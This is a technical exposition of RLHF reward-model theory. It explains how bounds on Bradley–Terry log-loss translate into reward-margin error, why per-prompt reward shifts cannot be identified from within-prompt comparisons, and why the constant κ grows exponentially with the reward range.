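# From Bradley–Terry log-loss to reward error: sigmoid curvature, the reward-range constant and per-prompt shifts

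## What does a bound on Bradley–Terry log-loss control?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score each response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Developers fit the reward model by minimising log-loss, which measures how well it predicts the response a person will prefer. The next stage of training uses the scores themselves, so theorists have asked how wrong the scores can be when the predictions are good. Most of their bounds include a factor that grows exponentially with the spread of the rewards.

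### Prompts, labels and margins

The data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a label recording which response a person preferred. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The label is a single bit, so it doesn't record how much better that answer was.

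To get from such bits to scores, one needs a model of how people choose. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, writes each strength as e^r, where r is an unbounded score, and obtains the form that RLHF uses. For a prompt x and responses y and y′,

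P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and r(x,y) is the reward of response y to prompt x. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation of human preferences. The theory assumes that the labels follow the model exactly, for some unknown true reward function.

The difference inside the sigmoid is the reward margin, Δ. For a given pair, Δ* is the true margin, Δ̂ is the margin under the fitted reward model, and δ = Δ̂ − Δ* is the margin error. At a margin of 0, each response has a 50% chance of winning. The better response's chance rises to 73% at a margin of 1, 95% at 3, and 99.97% at 8, after which larger margins barely change it.

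Most theorems also need a cap on the margins. The reward range, R, is the largest absolute margin allowed between two responses to one prompt; if all rewards lie between 0 and some B, then R = B. This cap is a substantive assumption about people because it limits how strong their preferences can be. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the true rewards between 0 and 1, so in its Bradley–Terry setting no preference can be stronger than 73 to 27, whereas R = 8 allows preferences that are practically unanimous.

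### From log-loss to a divergence between probabilities

For one labelled pair, with y_w the response that won and y_l the one that lost, the log-loss is

−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

Log-loss is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A reward model that gives both responses the same score has a log-loss of log 2, or 0.693 nats, whichever response wins. If the model scores one response 5 higher than the other, the loss is 0.007 nats if that response wins and 5.007 if it loses. The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the reward function in the chosen class with the lowest total log-loss on the data.

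Now fix a pair and average over the label. Let p = σ(Δ*) be the true probability that the first response wins and q = σ(Δ̂) the fitted one. The expected loss is −p log q − (1−p) log(1−q), which is smallest at q = p. Subtracting that smallest value leaves

kl(p,q) = p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the fitted label distributions. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Averaging over pairs as well gives an identity that Li, Han and Jun (2026), in *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression*, state for prediction with log-loss in general:

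excess log-loss = average of kl(σ(Δ*), σ(Δ̂)).

Excess log-loss is the expected log-loss of the fitted model minus that of the true preference probabilities. This involves no approximation and requires no condition on the size of the rewards.

In practice, developers observe the log-loss, not the excess. To get the excess, they would have to subtract the entropy of the labels, which is 0.693 nats for a pair whose label is a coin flip and about 0.003 nats for a pair with a true margin of 8. A held-out loss of 0.5 nats could therefore come from a nearly perfect reward model of people who often disagree or from a poor model of people who rarely do. Theoretical analyses avoid this problem by directly bounding the distance between the MLE's probabilities and the true ones, using the number of comparisons and the size of the class.

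### The standard guarantee for the MLE

Theorists usually state that bound in squared Hellinger distance. For two yes/no probabilities p and q it is

D²(p,q) = (√p − √q)² + (√(1−p) − √(1−q))²,

which runs from 0, when the two agree, to 2, when each makes certain what the other makes impossible. Some works put a factor of ½ in front, among them *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (2026), so constants from different papers can differ by 2 for no deeper reason.

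Suppose the class contains N reward functions, one of which is the true one, and the data are n independent comparisons. Then, with probability at least 1 − α,

average of D²(σ(Δ*), σ(Δ̂)) ≤ 2 log(N/α)/n,

where Δ̂ is the MLE's margin and the average runs over new pairs drawn in the same way as the data. This is the form in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), a paper on learning from preferences, which credits the result to a line of statistical work from the 1990s onwards. Nothing in it is special to preferences. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) has the same bound, with the same constant, for policies that imitate an expert.

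The proof is short. Take any candidate r and one random comparison, and consider the square root of the likelihood ratio: the probability that r gives to the observed label, divided by the probability that the true reward function gives to it, under a square root. Averaging over the label turns this into √(pq) + √((1−p)(1−q)), which equals 1 − ½D². The comparisons are independent, so the expectations multiply, and over the whole dataset the product has expectation at most exp(−½n·avg D²). Markov's inequality, with the failure probability α split evenly over the N candidates, then gives for all of them at once

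½ (log-likelihood of r − log-likelihood of the truth) ≤ log(N/α) − ½n·avg D².

The class contains the true model, so the MLE fits the data at least as well as the true model does. The left side is therefore at least zero for the MLE, and rearranging gives the bound.

The square root is also the reason for using Hellinger distance rather than excess log-loss. If a reward function gives almost no probability to an event that happens once in a million comparisons, its expected log-loss may be very large, even though a sample of ten thousand comparisons would probably not include the event. Hellinger distance is bounded, so it avoids this problem. Squared Hellinger distance also never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an inequality that *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Multivariate Log-concave Densities* (2018) uses to pass from likelihoods to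 distances. A small excess log-loss therefore always implies a small Hellinger distance. The converse requires bounded rewards and loses at most a factor that grows linearly with R, which is mild by the standards of this subject.

With a million candidate reward functions, a 5% failure probability and 10,000 comparisons, the right side of the bound is 0.0034. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so squaring that number to a trillion slightly less than doubles the bound. Real reward models have continuous parameters, so the number of candidates is infinite. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) handles this case by counting the small brackets of probability functions needed to cover the class. For rewards that are linear in d features, the logarithm of that count is of order d, up to a logarithmic factor.

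Without the assumption that the class contains the truth, minimizing expected log-loss still selects the candidate closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence, but that candidate may not be the closest by other measures. Li and colleagues construct classes of two predictors, with all probabilities between ¼ and ¾, in which the predictor with the lower expected log-loss has the larger average error. In one instance, its average error is 0.05, while the other predictor's is 0.01. More data does not help, because the problem comes from the expected loss rather than from sampling.

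Even when the truth is in the class, the bound limits the error in probabilities only on average over the kind of pair that the data collectors sampled. If some pairs make up one in a thousand of the sample, perhaps because they contain a style of response that the old language model rarely produced, their average D² could be a thousand times the overall bound. In the example above that is 3.4, but D² cannot exceed 2, so the bound does not constrain the error on these pairs. Reinforcement learning tends to move a language model towards responses that were once rare, so guarantees for the trained model need a further factor, called a coverage coefficient, to relate the error on the sampled pairs to the error on the responses it now produces.

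### The same margin error at 0 and at 8

Accurate probabilities on the sampled pairs can still leave large errors in the margins. If a fitted margin is wrong by 3, the resulting increase in log-loss depends almost entirely on the true margin. The last column of the table shows roughly how many comparisons the guarantee needs to exclude a reward function that makes the given error on every pair, again with a million candidates and a 5% failure probability.

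| True margin | Fitted margin | True probability | Fitted probability | Excess log-loss (nats) | D² | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.9526 | 0.855 | 0.31 | 110 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.99966 | 0.99331 | 0.0054 | 0.0040 | 8,300 |
| 8 | 11 | 0.99966 | 0.99998 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 | 166,000 |

Fitting a margin of 3 when the true margin is 0 raises expected log-loss about 160 times as much as fitting 5 when the true margin is 8. The reason is how far each fit misjudges the number of upsets, the comparisons that the favoured response loses. In 10,000 comparisons at a true margin of 0, each response wins about 5,000 times, whereas a margin of 3 predicts about 470 upsets. Far fewer labels would reveal an error that large. At a true margin of 8, there are about 3 upsets in 10,000 comparisons, whereas a margin of 5 predicts 67. The two margins can still be told apart, but only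 by counting these rare upsets. Fitting 11 when the true margin is 8 raises log-loss even less, because it predicts a small fraction of one upset where about 3 are expected.

Some analyses discard part of this already small signal. Wu and colleagues replace the squared Hellinger distance D² with the squared difference between the two probabilities, which is never larger, and bound its average by 4 log(N/α)/n. This loses little when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but for a true margin of 8 and a fitted margin of 5, the squared difference is about 0.00004, a hundred times smaller than D².

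A bound on log-loss allows very different reward errors. An excess of 0.0054 nats is consistent with a reward model that is off by only 0.2 on every coin-flip pair, or with one that is exact on most coin-flip pairs and off by 3 on one in 160. It is also consistent with a model that is off by 3 on every pair, provided the true margins are all 8.

That last error does no harm in a system that only picks the winner of a pair, because the better response still ranks first. But its size matters under the standard RLHF objective, which Liu and colleagues describe as the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Under that objective, a margin of 5 and a margin of 8 justify different amounts of movement.

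Two problems make it hard to turn a bound on log-loss into a bound on reward error. First, the likelihood depends only on margins, the differences between rewards for the same prompt. Adding a number c(x) to the rewards of all responses to a prompt x, with a different number for each prompt, changes no preference probability, so a reward model can have zero excess log-loss and still be arbitrarily far from the true reward on every response. Second, although these shifts leave margins unchanged, a small error in probability can correspond to a large error in margin where the sigmoid is nearly flat. A bound that must hold for every pair in the reward range therefore depends on the inverse-slope constant κ, which is one over the smallest slope of the sigmoid between −R and R.

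## What can reward error mean if each prompt's rewards can be shifted freely?

Adding a per-prompt shift c(x) to a reward function r gives r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x), and the shift cancels from every margin:

r′(x,y) − r′(x,y′) = r(x,y) + c(x) − r(x,y′) − c(x) = r(x,y) − r(x,y′),

so r and r′ give every dataset the same likelihood.

So no amount of preference data can bound the plain squared error, the average of (r̂(x,y) − r*(x,y))². Adding 1,000 to every score of a perfect reward model raises the squared error from zero to a million but leaves the log-loss unchanged. Restricting all rewards to between 0 and some B limits the squared error to B², but in general this limit does not shrink with more comparisons.

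*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Comparisons cannot distinguish equivalent functions, so a usable measure of reward error must give the same value for all of them.

### Margin error and centred error

The error on a single response is e(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − r*(x,y). A per-prompt shift adds c(x) to e, but c(x) cancels in the margin error δ = e(x,y) − e(x,y′). The squared margin error is the average of δ² over the pairs that annotators see.

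We can also remove the shift using single responses, by subtracting from e(x,y) the number c(x) that minimizes the average of (e(x,y) − c(x))² over the responses to each prompt. This c(x) is the average of e over those responses, and the minimum is the variance of e within the prompt. Averaging this variance over prompts gives the centred reward error.

The two measures are closely related. Fix a prompt and let y and y′ be independent draws from the same distribution. Then e(y) and e(y′) have the same mean, so their difference has mean zero, and its variance is the sum of their variances:

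E[(e(y) − e(y′))²] = 2 Var(e).

Data collectors often take the two responses from different sources, such as a new language model and an older one. If e has mean m₀ and variance V₀ under the first source, and m₁ and V₁ under the second, then for independent draws

E[(e(y) − e(y′))²] = V₀ + V₁ + (m₀ − m₁)².

The extra term measures how much the reward model overrates one source relative to the other, on average. If a reward model overrates every response from the new language model by 3 and is otherwise exact, its error has zero variance within each source, but its squared margin error is 9. Over an equal mixture of the two sources, the centred error is ½(V₀ + V₁) + ¼(m₀ − m₁)², so the squared margin error is between two and four times the centred error.

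It matters that the two responses in a pair are independent. If the collectors pair each response with a close paraphrase of itself, the two reward errors can nearly cancel, so every margin error can be tiny even when the variance of the error across all responses is large.

As an example, take a prompt with three equally likely responses.

| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Error e | Error after the best shift |
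|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 13 | 9 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 11 | 11 | 1 |

The plain squared error is (81 + 100 + 121)/3, or about 100.67. The best shift, 10, accounts for 100 of that and leaves a centred error of 2/3. Two independent draws give nine ordered pairs. Three contain the same response twice, so their margin error is zero. Four have a squared margin error of 1, and two have a squared margin error of 4. The average is 12/9, which is twice the centred error, as the identity states.

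Annotators don't compare a response with itself, though, so the average should be over pairs of distinct responses, which gives (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. In general, with K equally likely responses, the factor of 2 becomes 2K/(K − 1), which is 3 here. If instead the first response is always A and the second is B or C with equal probability, the formula for two sources gives 0 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5, which matches the direct average of 1 and 4.

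The shift of 10 doesn't change any predictions, but the remaining error does. The fitted probability that A beats C is 88%, while the true probability is 98%.

### Responses that no chain of comparisons connects

At best, the data leave only one free shift per prompt. Suppose a prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, and annotators compare only A with B and C with D. Adding 7 to the rewards of both C and D doesn't change the predicted probabilities for either comparison, but it could change which of the four responses has the highest reward.

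Statisticians describe this with a comparison graph, which has a point for each item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that if the graph splits into unconnected groups, no amount of data can rank items from different groups. The per-prompt shift is an instance of this, since RLHF annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt and no line joins one prompt's responses to another's. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that their analysis extends to comparisons across prompts, which would add such lines.

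Even when the graph is connected, small margin errors on the compared pairs can add up to large reward errors. If annotators compare 100 responses in a chain, each only with the next, and every fitted margin along the chain is too large by 0.1, the squared margin error on the compared pairs is 0.01. But the margin between the two ends is off by 9.9, and the centred squared error averages 8.3 over the 100 responses. Bong and Rinaldo use the graph's Laplacian, a matrix L for which eᵀLe is the average squared margin error on the compared pairs. Dividing that average by the second-smallest eigenvalue of L gives an upper limit on the total squared error after the best shift. The eigenvalue is 2/(d − 1) when annotators compare all pairs of d responses equally often, and far smaller for a long chain.

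All of this treats each response's reward as a separate unknown. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that classical results do not carry over directly to RLHF, where one network scores every prompt and response. The network's shared parameters can link the rewards of responses that no comparison connects.

A linear reward model shows how. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, one of which is the number of words in the response. Any comparison between responses of different lengths gives information about that feature's weight, which also applies to every other response, including those from unconnected groups. The number of words in the prompt, however, is the same for both responses, so comparisons give no information about its weight. As Liu and colleagues put it, only the parameter directions that affect reward differences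 are identifiable.

These ties are only as reliable as the assumption behind them. If annotators prefer long answers to history questions and short answers to arithmetic ones, a single weight for length will let preferences on one kind of prompt distort the rewards on the other.

### How theorems fix or avoid the shift

Zhu and colleagues study linear rewards, r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y) for a known feature vector φ, and require the entries of θ to sum to zero. With one prompt and a separate feature for each response, θ is the list of rewards, and the constraint removes the shift. If there are two prompts with three responses each, the constraint still allows some shifts, since raising every reward for one prompt by 1 and lowering every reward for the other by 1 leaves the sum unchanged.

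Their error measure avoids this difficulty. For n compared pairs, it is the square root of

(1/n) Σᵢ [(θ̂ − θ*)·(φ(xᵢ,yᵢ) − φ(xᵢ,yᵢ′))]².

The quantity in square brackets is the margin error on pair i, so their measure is the root-mean-square margin error on the data. It is called a seminorm because it can be zero for two different parameter vectors, and here it is zero whenever they differ only by per-prompt shifts. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on it that shrinks as 1/√n.

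The shift matters again when choosing a policy (a rule for producing responses), because the usual criterion is the policy's average reward, not a margin between responses. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses whose features are (1,1) and (1,0). Their difference is (0,1), so comparisons give no information about the first entry of θ, and the uncertainty about either response's own reward is unlimited. Subtracting a reference vector v = (1,0) from the features leaves only the margin between the two responses, which the data do constrain. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v. When each prompt has its own shift, however, the features of one response to one prompt are not a suitable reference. The reference has to average over the same prompts as the policy so that the shifts cancel.

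Zhan and colleagues' algorithm keeps every reward function whose likelihood is close to the highest. It scores each policy by its average reward minus that of a reference policy, taking the worst case over those reward functions, and chooses the policy with the best score. Without the subtraction, arbitrary shifts could determine which policy it chooses.

To see why, suppose two reward functions fit equally well. The first gives policies P and Q average rewards of 5 and 4, and the second gives them 1 and 1.5. The worst cases are 1 for P and 1.5 for Q, so the rule chooses Q. Adding 10 to every reward in the second function changes no preference probability, but the worst cases become 5 for P and 4 for Q, so the rule chooses P. Subtracting Q's average reward under each function cancels any such shift. P then scores 1 under the first function and −0.5 under the second, while Q scores 0 under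 both, so the rule chooses Q with or without the added 10.

Zhan and colleagues recommend using one of the two sources of the compared responses as the reference. Their guarantee then implies that the chosen policy is at least as good as that source, with high probability. They also define their coverage coefficient through differences, dividing the error in the target policy's advantage over the reference by the root-mean-square margin error on the data. The coefficient is therefore zero when the target and the reference coincide.

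Developers run into the same problem when they combine several reward models by taking the median or lowest score for each response. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that these statistics are meaningless if the models have different shifts. It adds a small multiple of (r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))² to the loss, which pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. With a single pair, this penalty can reach zero without changing the margin, but when three responses are all compared with one another, it reaches zero only if all three rewards are zero, so a large multiple would distort the margins.

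In a finite class, equivalent reward functions also inflate the number of candidates. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) therefore assumes a class in which no two functions have the same margins. It requires the class to contain a function with the true margins, which need not be the true reward function.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, fixes the shift in another way. It trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The starting point is the standard RLHF objective, with a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model π_ref. The policy that maximizes it is

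π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x,y) − V(x), with V(x) = β log Z(x).

DPO treats the left side as an implicit reward and fits it to the comparisons by log-loss. V(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from every margin. With the true rewards 4, 2 and 0 from the example, β = 1 and a uniform reference model, V is 3.04, and a perfectly trained policy has implicit rewards of 0.96, −1.04 and −3.04. Comparing these directly with the true rewards would give a squared error of 9.3, all of it due to the shift by V.

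*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version of DPO that gathers new comparisons during training. It avoids this mistake by working with the difference in reward between two responses, one from the policies trained so far and one from the reference model. The error is again the squared margin error, which is the squared difference between the implicit margin and the true one.

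If rewards belong to individual tokens, the pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time, comparisons leave even more undetermined. Suppose we add Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each token's reward, where a state is the prompt plus the text so far and Φ is any function of the state that is zero once the response is complete. When we sum the rewards over a response, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(prompt), which is a per-prompt shift. *From r to Q** (2024) shows that such changes preserve the preferences and the optimal policy, provided the compared responses start from the same state and run to completion. Comparisons of whole responses therefore cannot determine how much credit each token deserves.

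### Where the shift does no harm, and where it does

A per-prompt shift c(x) does not change the ranking of responses to the same prompt, so it has no effect on a system that generates several responses and returns the highest-scoring one. It also leaves the KL-regularized policy unchanged, because adding c(x) to every reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β).

The fitted rewards in the example, 13, 12 and 11, therefore lead to the same policy as 3, 2 and 1. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, that policy produces A, B and C with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The true rewards would give 87%, 12% and 2%, and the difference is due entirely to the centred error.

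A large shift can still make training harder. Rafailov and colleagues note that the shift doesn't change the optimum but can raise the variance of the gradient estimates that reinforcement-learning algorithms use. Developers reduce this variance by normalizing the rewards or by subtracting an estimate of each prompt's typical reward.

The shift does matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance to keep the best 30% of responses in a dataset, or applies one score threshold to every prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested such uses on HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, two datasets of responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For five of six reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26–35% in the other half, but 46–60% in HelpSteer2. Better responses in HelpSteer2 may explain some of that increase.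 But differences between prompts in HelpSteer2 accounted for 34–64% of the variation in the models' scores and almost none in the human ratings.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that subtracting each prompt's average score before comparing across prompts made selection worse. They estimated the averages from separately generated responses. The average helpfulness of the selected HelpSteer responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The three models trained on pairwise preferences lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, so their per-prompt offsets must contain useful information even though the Bradley–Terry likelihood does not determine them. This information plausibly comes from parameters shared across prompts, since a network that has learned to score evasive answers low will give every response a low score when all the answers to a prompt are evasive.

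Ratings can determine each prompt's offset directly. A squared-error loss on ratings changes when all of a prompt's scores shift, so it pulls the prompt's average score towards its average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without this part of the loss. At the larger of two model sizes, the models trained with it selected responses that people rated 0.12 points higher, but were slightly less accurate at ranking responses to the same prompt (75.3% against 76.1%).

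For models trained only on comparisons within prompts, theorems can guarantee margins but not offsets, and the relevant range is the spread of rewards within a prompt. Suppose the true rewards run from 0 to 2 on one prompt and from 100 to 102 on another. The overall span is 102, but the largest margin an annotator could face is 2, so R = 2. The inverse-slope constant κ is then about 9.5, whereas using the overall span would give about 2 × 10⁴⁴.

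## Where does the exponential factor come from?

Dividing an error in a preference probability by the slope of the sigmoid gives the corresponding error in the margin. A probability error of 0.001 corresponds to a margin error of 0.004 at a margin of 0, where the sigmoid is steepest, and to about 0.15 at a margin of 5. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this division as the source of the exponential factor in bounds for online RLHF, where developers collect new comparisons during training. The paper argues that large margins are common in practice, for instance when a question has only one correct answer.

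The factor is exponential because of the division, but the exponent depends on how the proof uses that step. The factor in the bound on squared margin error is of order e^R in some derivations and e^(2R) in others.

### The smallest slope

Differentiating the sigmoid gives

σ'(z) = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))² = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

At a given margin, the slope is therefore the probability that the first response wins times the probability that it loses, which is also the variance of the label. Its reciprocal is

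1/σ'(z) = (1 + e^(−z))²/e^(−z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z).

This equals 4 at z = 0 and grows in both directions, so the smallest slope on [−R, R] is at the two ends. The inverse-slope constant is

κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R).

| R | Strongest preference allowed | Comparisons per upset at margin R | Smallest slope | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 3.7 | 0.197 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 8.4 | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 21 | 0.045 | 22 |
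| 5 | 99.33% | 149 | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 8 | 99.966% | 2,982 | 0.00034 | 2,983 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,027 | 0.000045 | 22,028 |

For large R, κ is almost exactly the average number of comparisons needed to see one upset in the most lopsided pair. One can also get κ from the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of the sigmoid, which turns a probability back into a margin. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if all probabilities stay between ε and 1 − ε, the slope of the logit is at most 1/(ε(1 − ε)). This bound equals κ when ε is the upset probability at margin R.

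The constant grows quickly with the number of steps in a task. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) studies people's preferences between whole trajectories of H steps, where each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The total rewards of two trajectories can differ by as much as H, so R = H and κ = 2 + e^H + e^(−H). With 20 steps, κ is about 485 million. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) likewise notes that with a sigmoid, the constant for converting probabilities to rewards is exponential in H.

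The exponential factor comes from the tails of the sigmoid, where each additional unit of margin divides the probability that the lower-reward response is preferred by about e. Not every link between margins and probabilities produces such a factor. Wu and Sun also consider the linear link (1 + z)/2 for margins between −1 and 1, which has slope ½ everywhere and therefore inverse slope 2. Stretching that link to cover [−R, R] gives an inverse slope of 2R, which grows only linearly with R.

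The next three derivations assume that the true and fitted margins lie in [−R, R]. Each gives an inequality for a single pair, and averaging both sides over pairs gives the same inequality for the average squared margin error.

### Through the probabilities: a factor of κ²/2

The most direct derivation goes from log-loss to probabilities and then from probabilities to margins. Pinsker's inequality, a standard lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, takes care of the first step. For two yes/no probabilities it is

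kl(p,q) ≥ 2(p − q)².

For the second step, the mean value theorem gives some margin ξ between Δ* and Δ̂ at which

σ(Δ̂) − σ(Δ*) = σ'(ξ)δ.

Since ξ also lies in [−R, R], the slope there is at least 1/κ, and so |δ| ≤ κ|p − q|. Squaring this and applying Pinsker's inequality yields

δ² ≤ κ²(p − q)² ≤ (κ²/2) × excess log-loss.

Several published proofs use the mean value step in this form. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) studies online learning from preferences with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so R = 1, and it uses the simpler constant 2e (about 5.4) instead of the exact one (about 5.1). Squaring 2e multiplies the bound on the total squared probability error by 4e² (about 30), which raises the leading constant from 6 to 24e² (about 177).

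Wu and colleagues use the same reward range but multiply the squared probability error by 2e (about 5.4) instead of (2e)² = 4e². The smaller factor is too small even at a margin of 0, where the square of a small margin error is 16 times the squared probability error. Because R is 1, using 4e² changes only a numerical constant, but for a general R the same mistake would replace κ² with κ and so halve the exponent.

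*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) allows an arbitrary cap on rewards. It bounds the sigmoid's smallest slope from below by 1/(3 + e^R), in the notation used here, and bounds the difference in probability by the Hellinger distance. Squaring the result gives a factor of (3 + e^R)², so the resulting sample size grows like e^(2R).

### Through the curvature of the loss: a factor of 2κ

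A shorter derivation never mentions the difference in probability. For a pair whose first response wins with probability p = σ(Δ*), the expected log-loss of a candidate margin z is

L(z) = log(1 + e^z) − pz.

Its first derivative is L'(z) = σ(z) − p, which is zero at the true margin. Its second derivative is L''(z) = σ'(z), so the curvature of the loss equals the slope of the sigmoid. A second-order Taylor expansion around Δ* has no linear term, which leaves

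excess log-loss = L(Δ̂) − L(Δ*) = ½σ'(ξ)δ²

for some ξ between the two margins, though usually not the same ξ as before. Since σ'(ξ) ≥ 1/κ,

δ² ≤ 2κ × excess log-loss.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, prove this lemma for dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two actions and observes which one a person prefers. They note that the excess log-loss is a Bregman divergence, the gap at the fitted margin between the convex function log(1 + e^z) and its tangent line drawn at the true margin. Where the function is nearly straight, the tangent line stays close to it for a long way, so a large margin error leaves only a small gap.

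The same expansion also bounds the loss from above. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds ¼, so

δ²/(2κ) ≤ excess log-loss ≤ δ²/8.

The exponential factor therefore appears only when bounding reward error in terms of log-loss. In the other direction, small margin errors always imply low excess log-loss, whatever the reward range. Proofs rely on this second direction when they replace an infinite class of reward functions with a finite grid. For example, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) shows that if two reward functions differ by at most ε on every response, the squared Hellinger distance between their preference probabilities is at most 2ε. Wu and Sun's bounds likewise depend polynomially on the inverse of the smallest slope but only logarithmically on the inverse of the largest.

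### Why the first derivation loses a factor of κ

At R = 5, the derivation through the probabilities gives a factor of about 11,300, and the derivation through the curvature gives 301. The first factor is κ/4 times the second. This ratio is close to 1 when R is small, so the choice of proof hardly matters for rewards between 0 and 1, but it grows to about 750 at R = 8 and 5,500 at R = 10.

Both steps in the first derivation are valid, and each can be tight, but they are tight for different pairs. For small errors, Pinsker's inequality is nearly an equality when the true probability is ½. The bound on the slope is an equality only at a margin of R or −R, where the label is nearly certain. There the Kullback–Leibler divergence is much larger than Pinsker's inequality suggests. For small errors it is approximately

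kl(p,q) ≈ (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)),

and at a margin of R this is κ/4 times as large as 2(p − q)².

The denominator contains p(1 − p), the variance of the label. Suppose annotators compare one pair 10,000 times. If the true margin is 0, the share of wins estimates the win probability with a standard error of 0.005. If the true margin is 5, the standard error is about 0.0008, because nearly every label is the same. Dividing by the sigmoid's slope gives a standard error for the margin of 0.02 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. Using the standard error of 0.005 at a margin of 5 would give 0.75, which is about six times too large. The squared standard error would be about 38 times too large, and this factor is κ/4 at R = 5.

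Saturation has two effects that partly cancel. It makes the probability less sensitive to the margin, which multiplies the squared error by κ², and it makes the probability easier to estimate, which divides the squared error by κ. Pinsker's inequality treats every label as though it had the variance of a fair coin flip, so the derivation through the probabilities includes the factor of κ² but misses the reduction by κ.

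The earlier example, with a true margin of 8, a fitted margin of 5 and R = 8, shows the effect. The excess log-loss is 0.0054 nats and the margin error is 3. From that log-loss, the curvature derivation gives an upper bound of 5.7 on the error. The derivation through the probabilities gives an upper bound of 155, which is useless because two margins between −8 and 8 cannot differ by more than 16.

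### Through an angle: a factor of κ for Hellinger distance

The MLE guarantee bounds the squared Hellinger distance D². Converting that to excess log-loss first would loosen the bound by the factor linear in R mentioned earlier. Zhang and colleagues' analysis has a similar factor: its bound on the total excess log-loss over past comparisons is proportional to the cap on the rewards. A different derivation goes directly from D² to the margin and avoids this factor.

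Each probability p corresponds to the point (√p, √(1 − p)). The squares of its coordinates add up to 1, so the point lies on a quarter of the unit circle. Its position on the arc is given by the angle φ = arcsin √p, which runs from 0 to π/2. The Hellinger distance D is the straight-line distance between the points for p and q. If ψ is the angle between them, then D = 2 sin(ψ/2).

A straight line between two points on the arc is shorter than the arc itself, but not by much. The worst case is the whole quarter circle, where the straight line has length √2 and the arc has length π/2. Hence

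ψ² ≤ (π²/8)D².

It remains to relate the angle to the margin. By the chain rule, the derivative of arcsin √σ(z) is

σ'(z)/(2√(σ(z)(1 − σ(z)))) = ½√σ'(z).

As the margin changes, the angle therefore moves at a rate set by the square root of the slope. On [−R, R] that rate is at least 1/(2√κ), so |δ| ≤ 2√κ ψ. Squaring and combining the two inequalities gives

δ² ≤ 4κψ² ≤ (π²/2)κD².

For authors whose squared Hellinger distance is half of D², the factor is π²κ.

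The angle works because arcsin √p is a variance-stabilizing transformation. With n labels, the estimated angle has a standard error of about 1/(2√n) whether the pair is a coin flip or nearly certain. For the pair with a true margin of 8 and a fitted margin of 5, this derivation bounds the error by 7.7. The curvature bound is slightly tighter, at 5.7, but this derivation starts from the quantity that the MLE guarantee controls.

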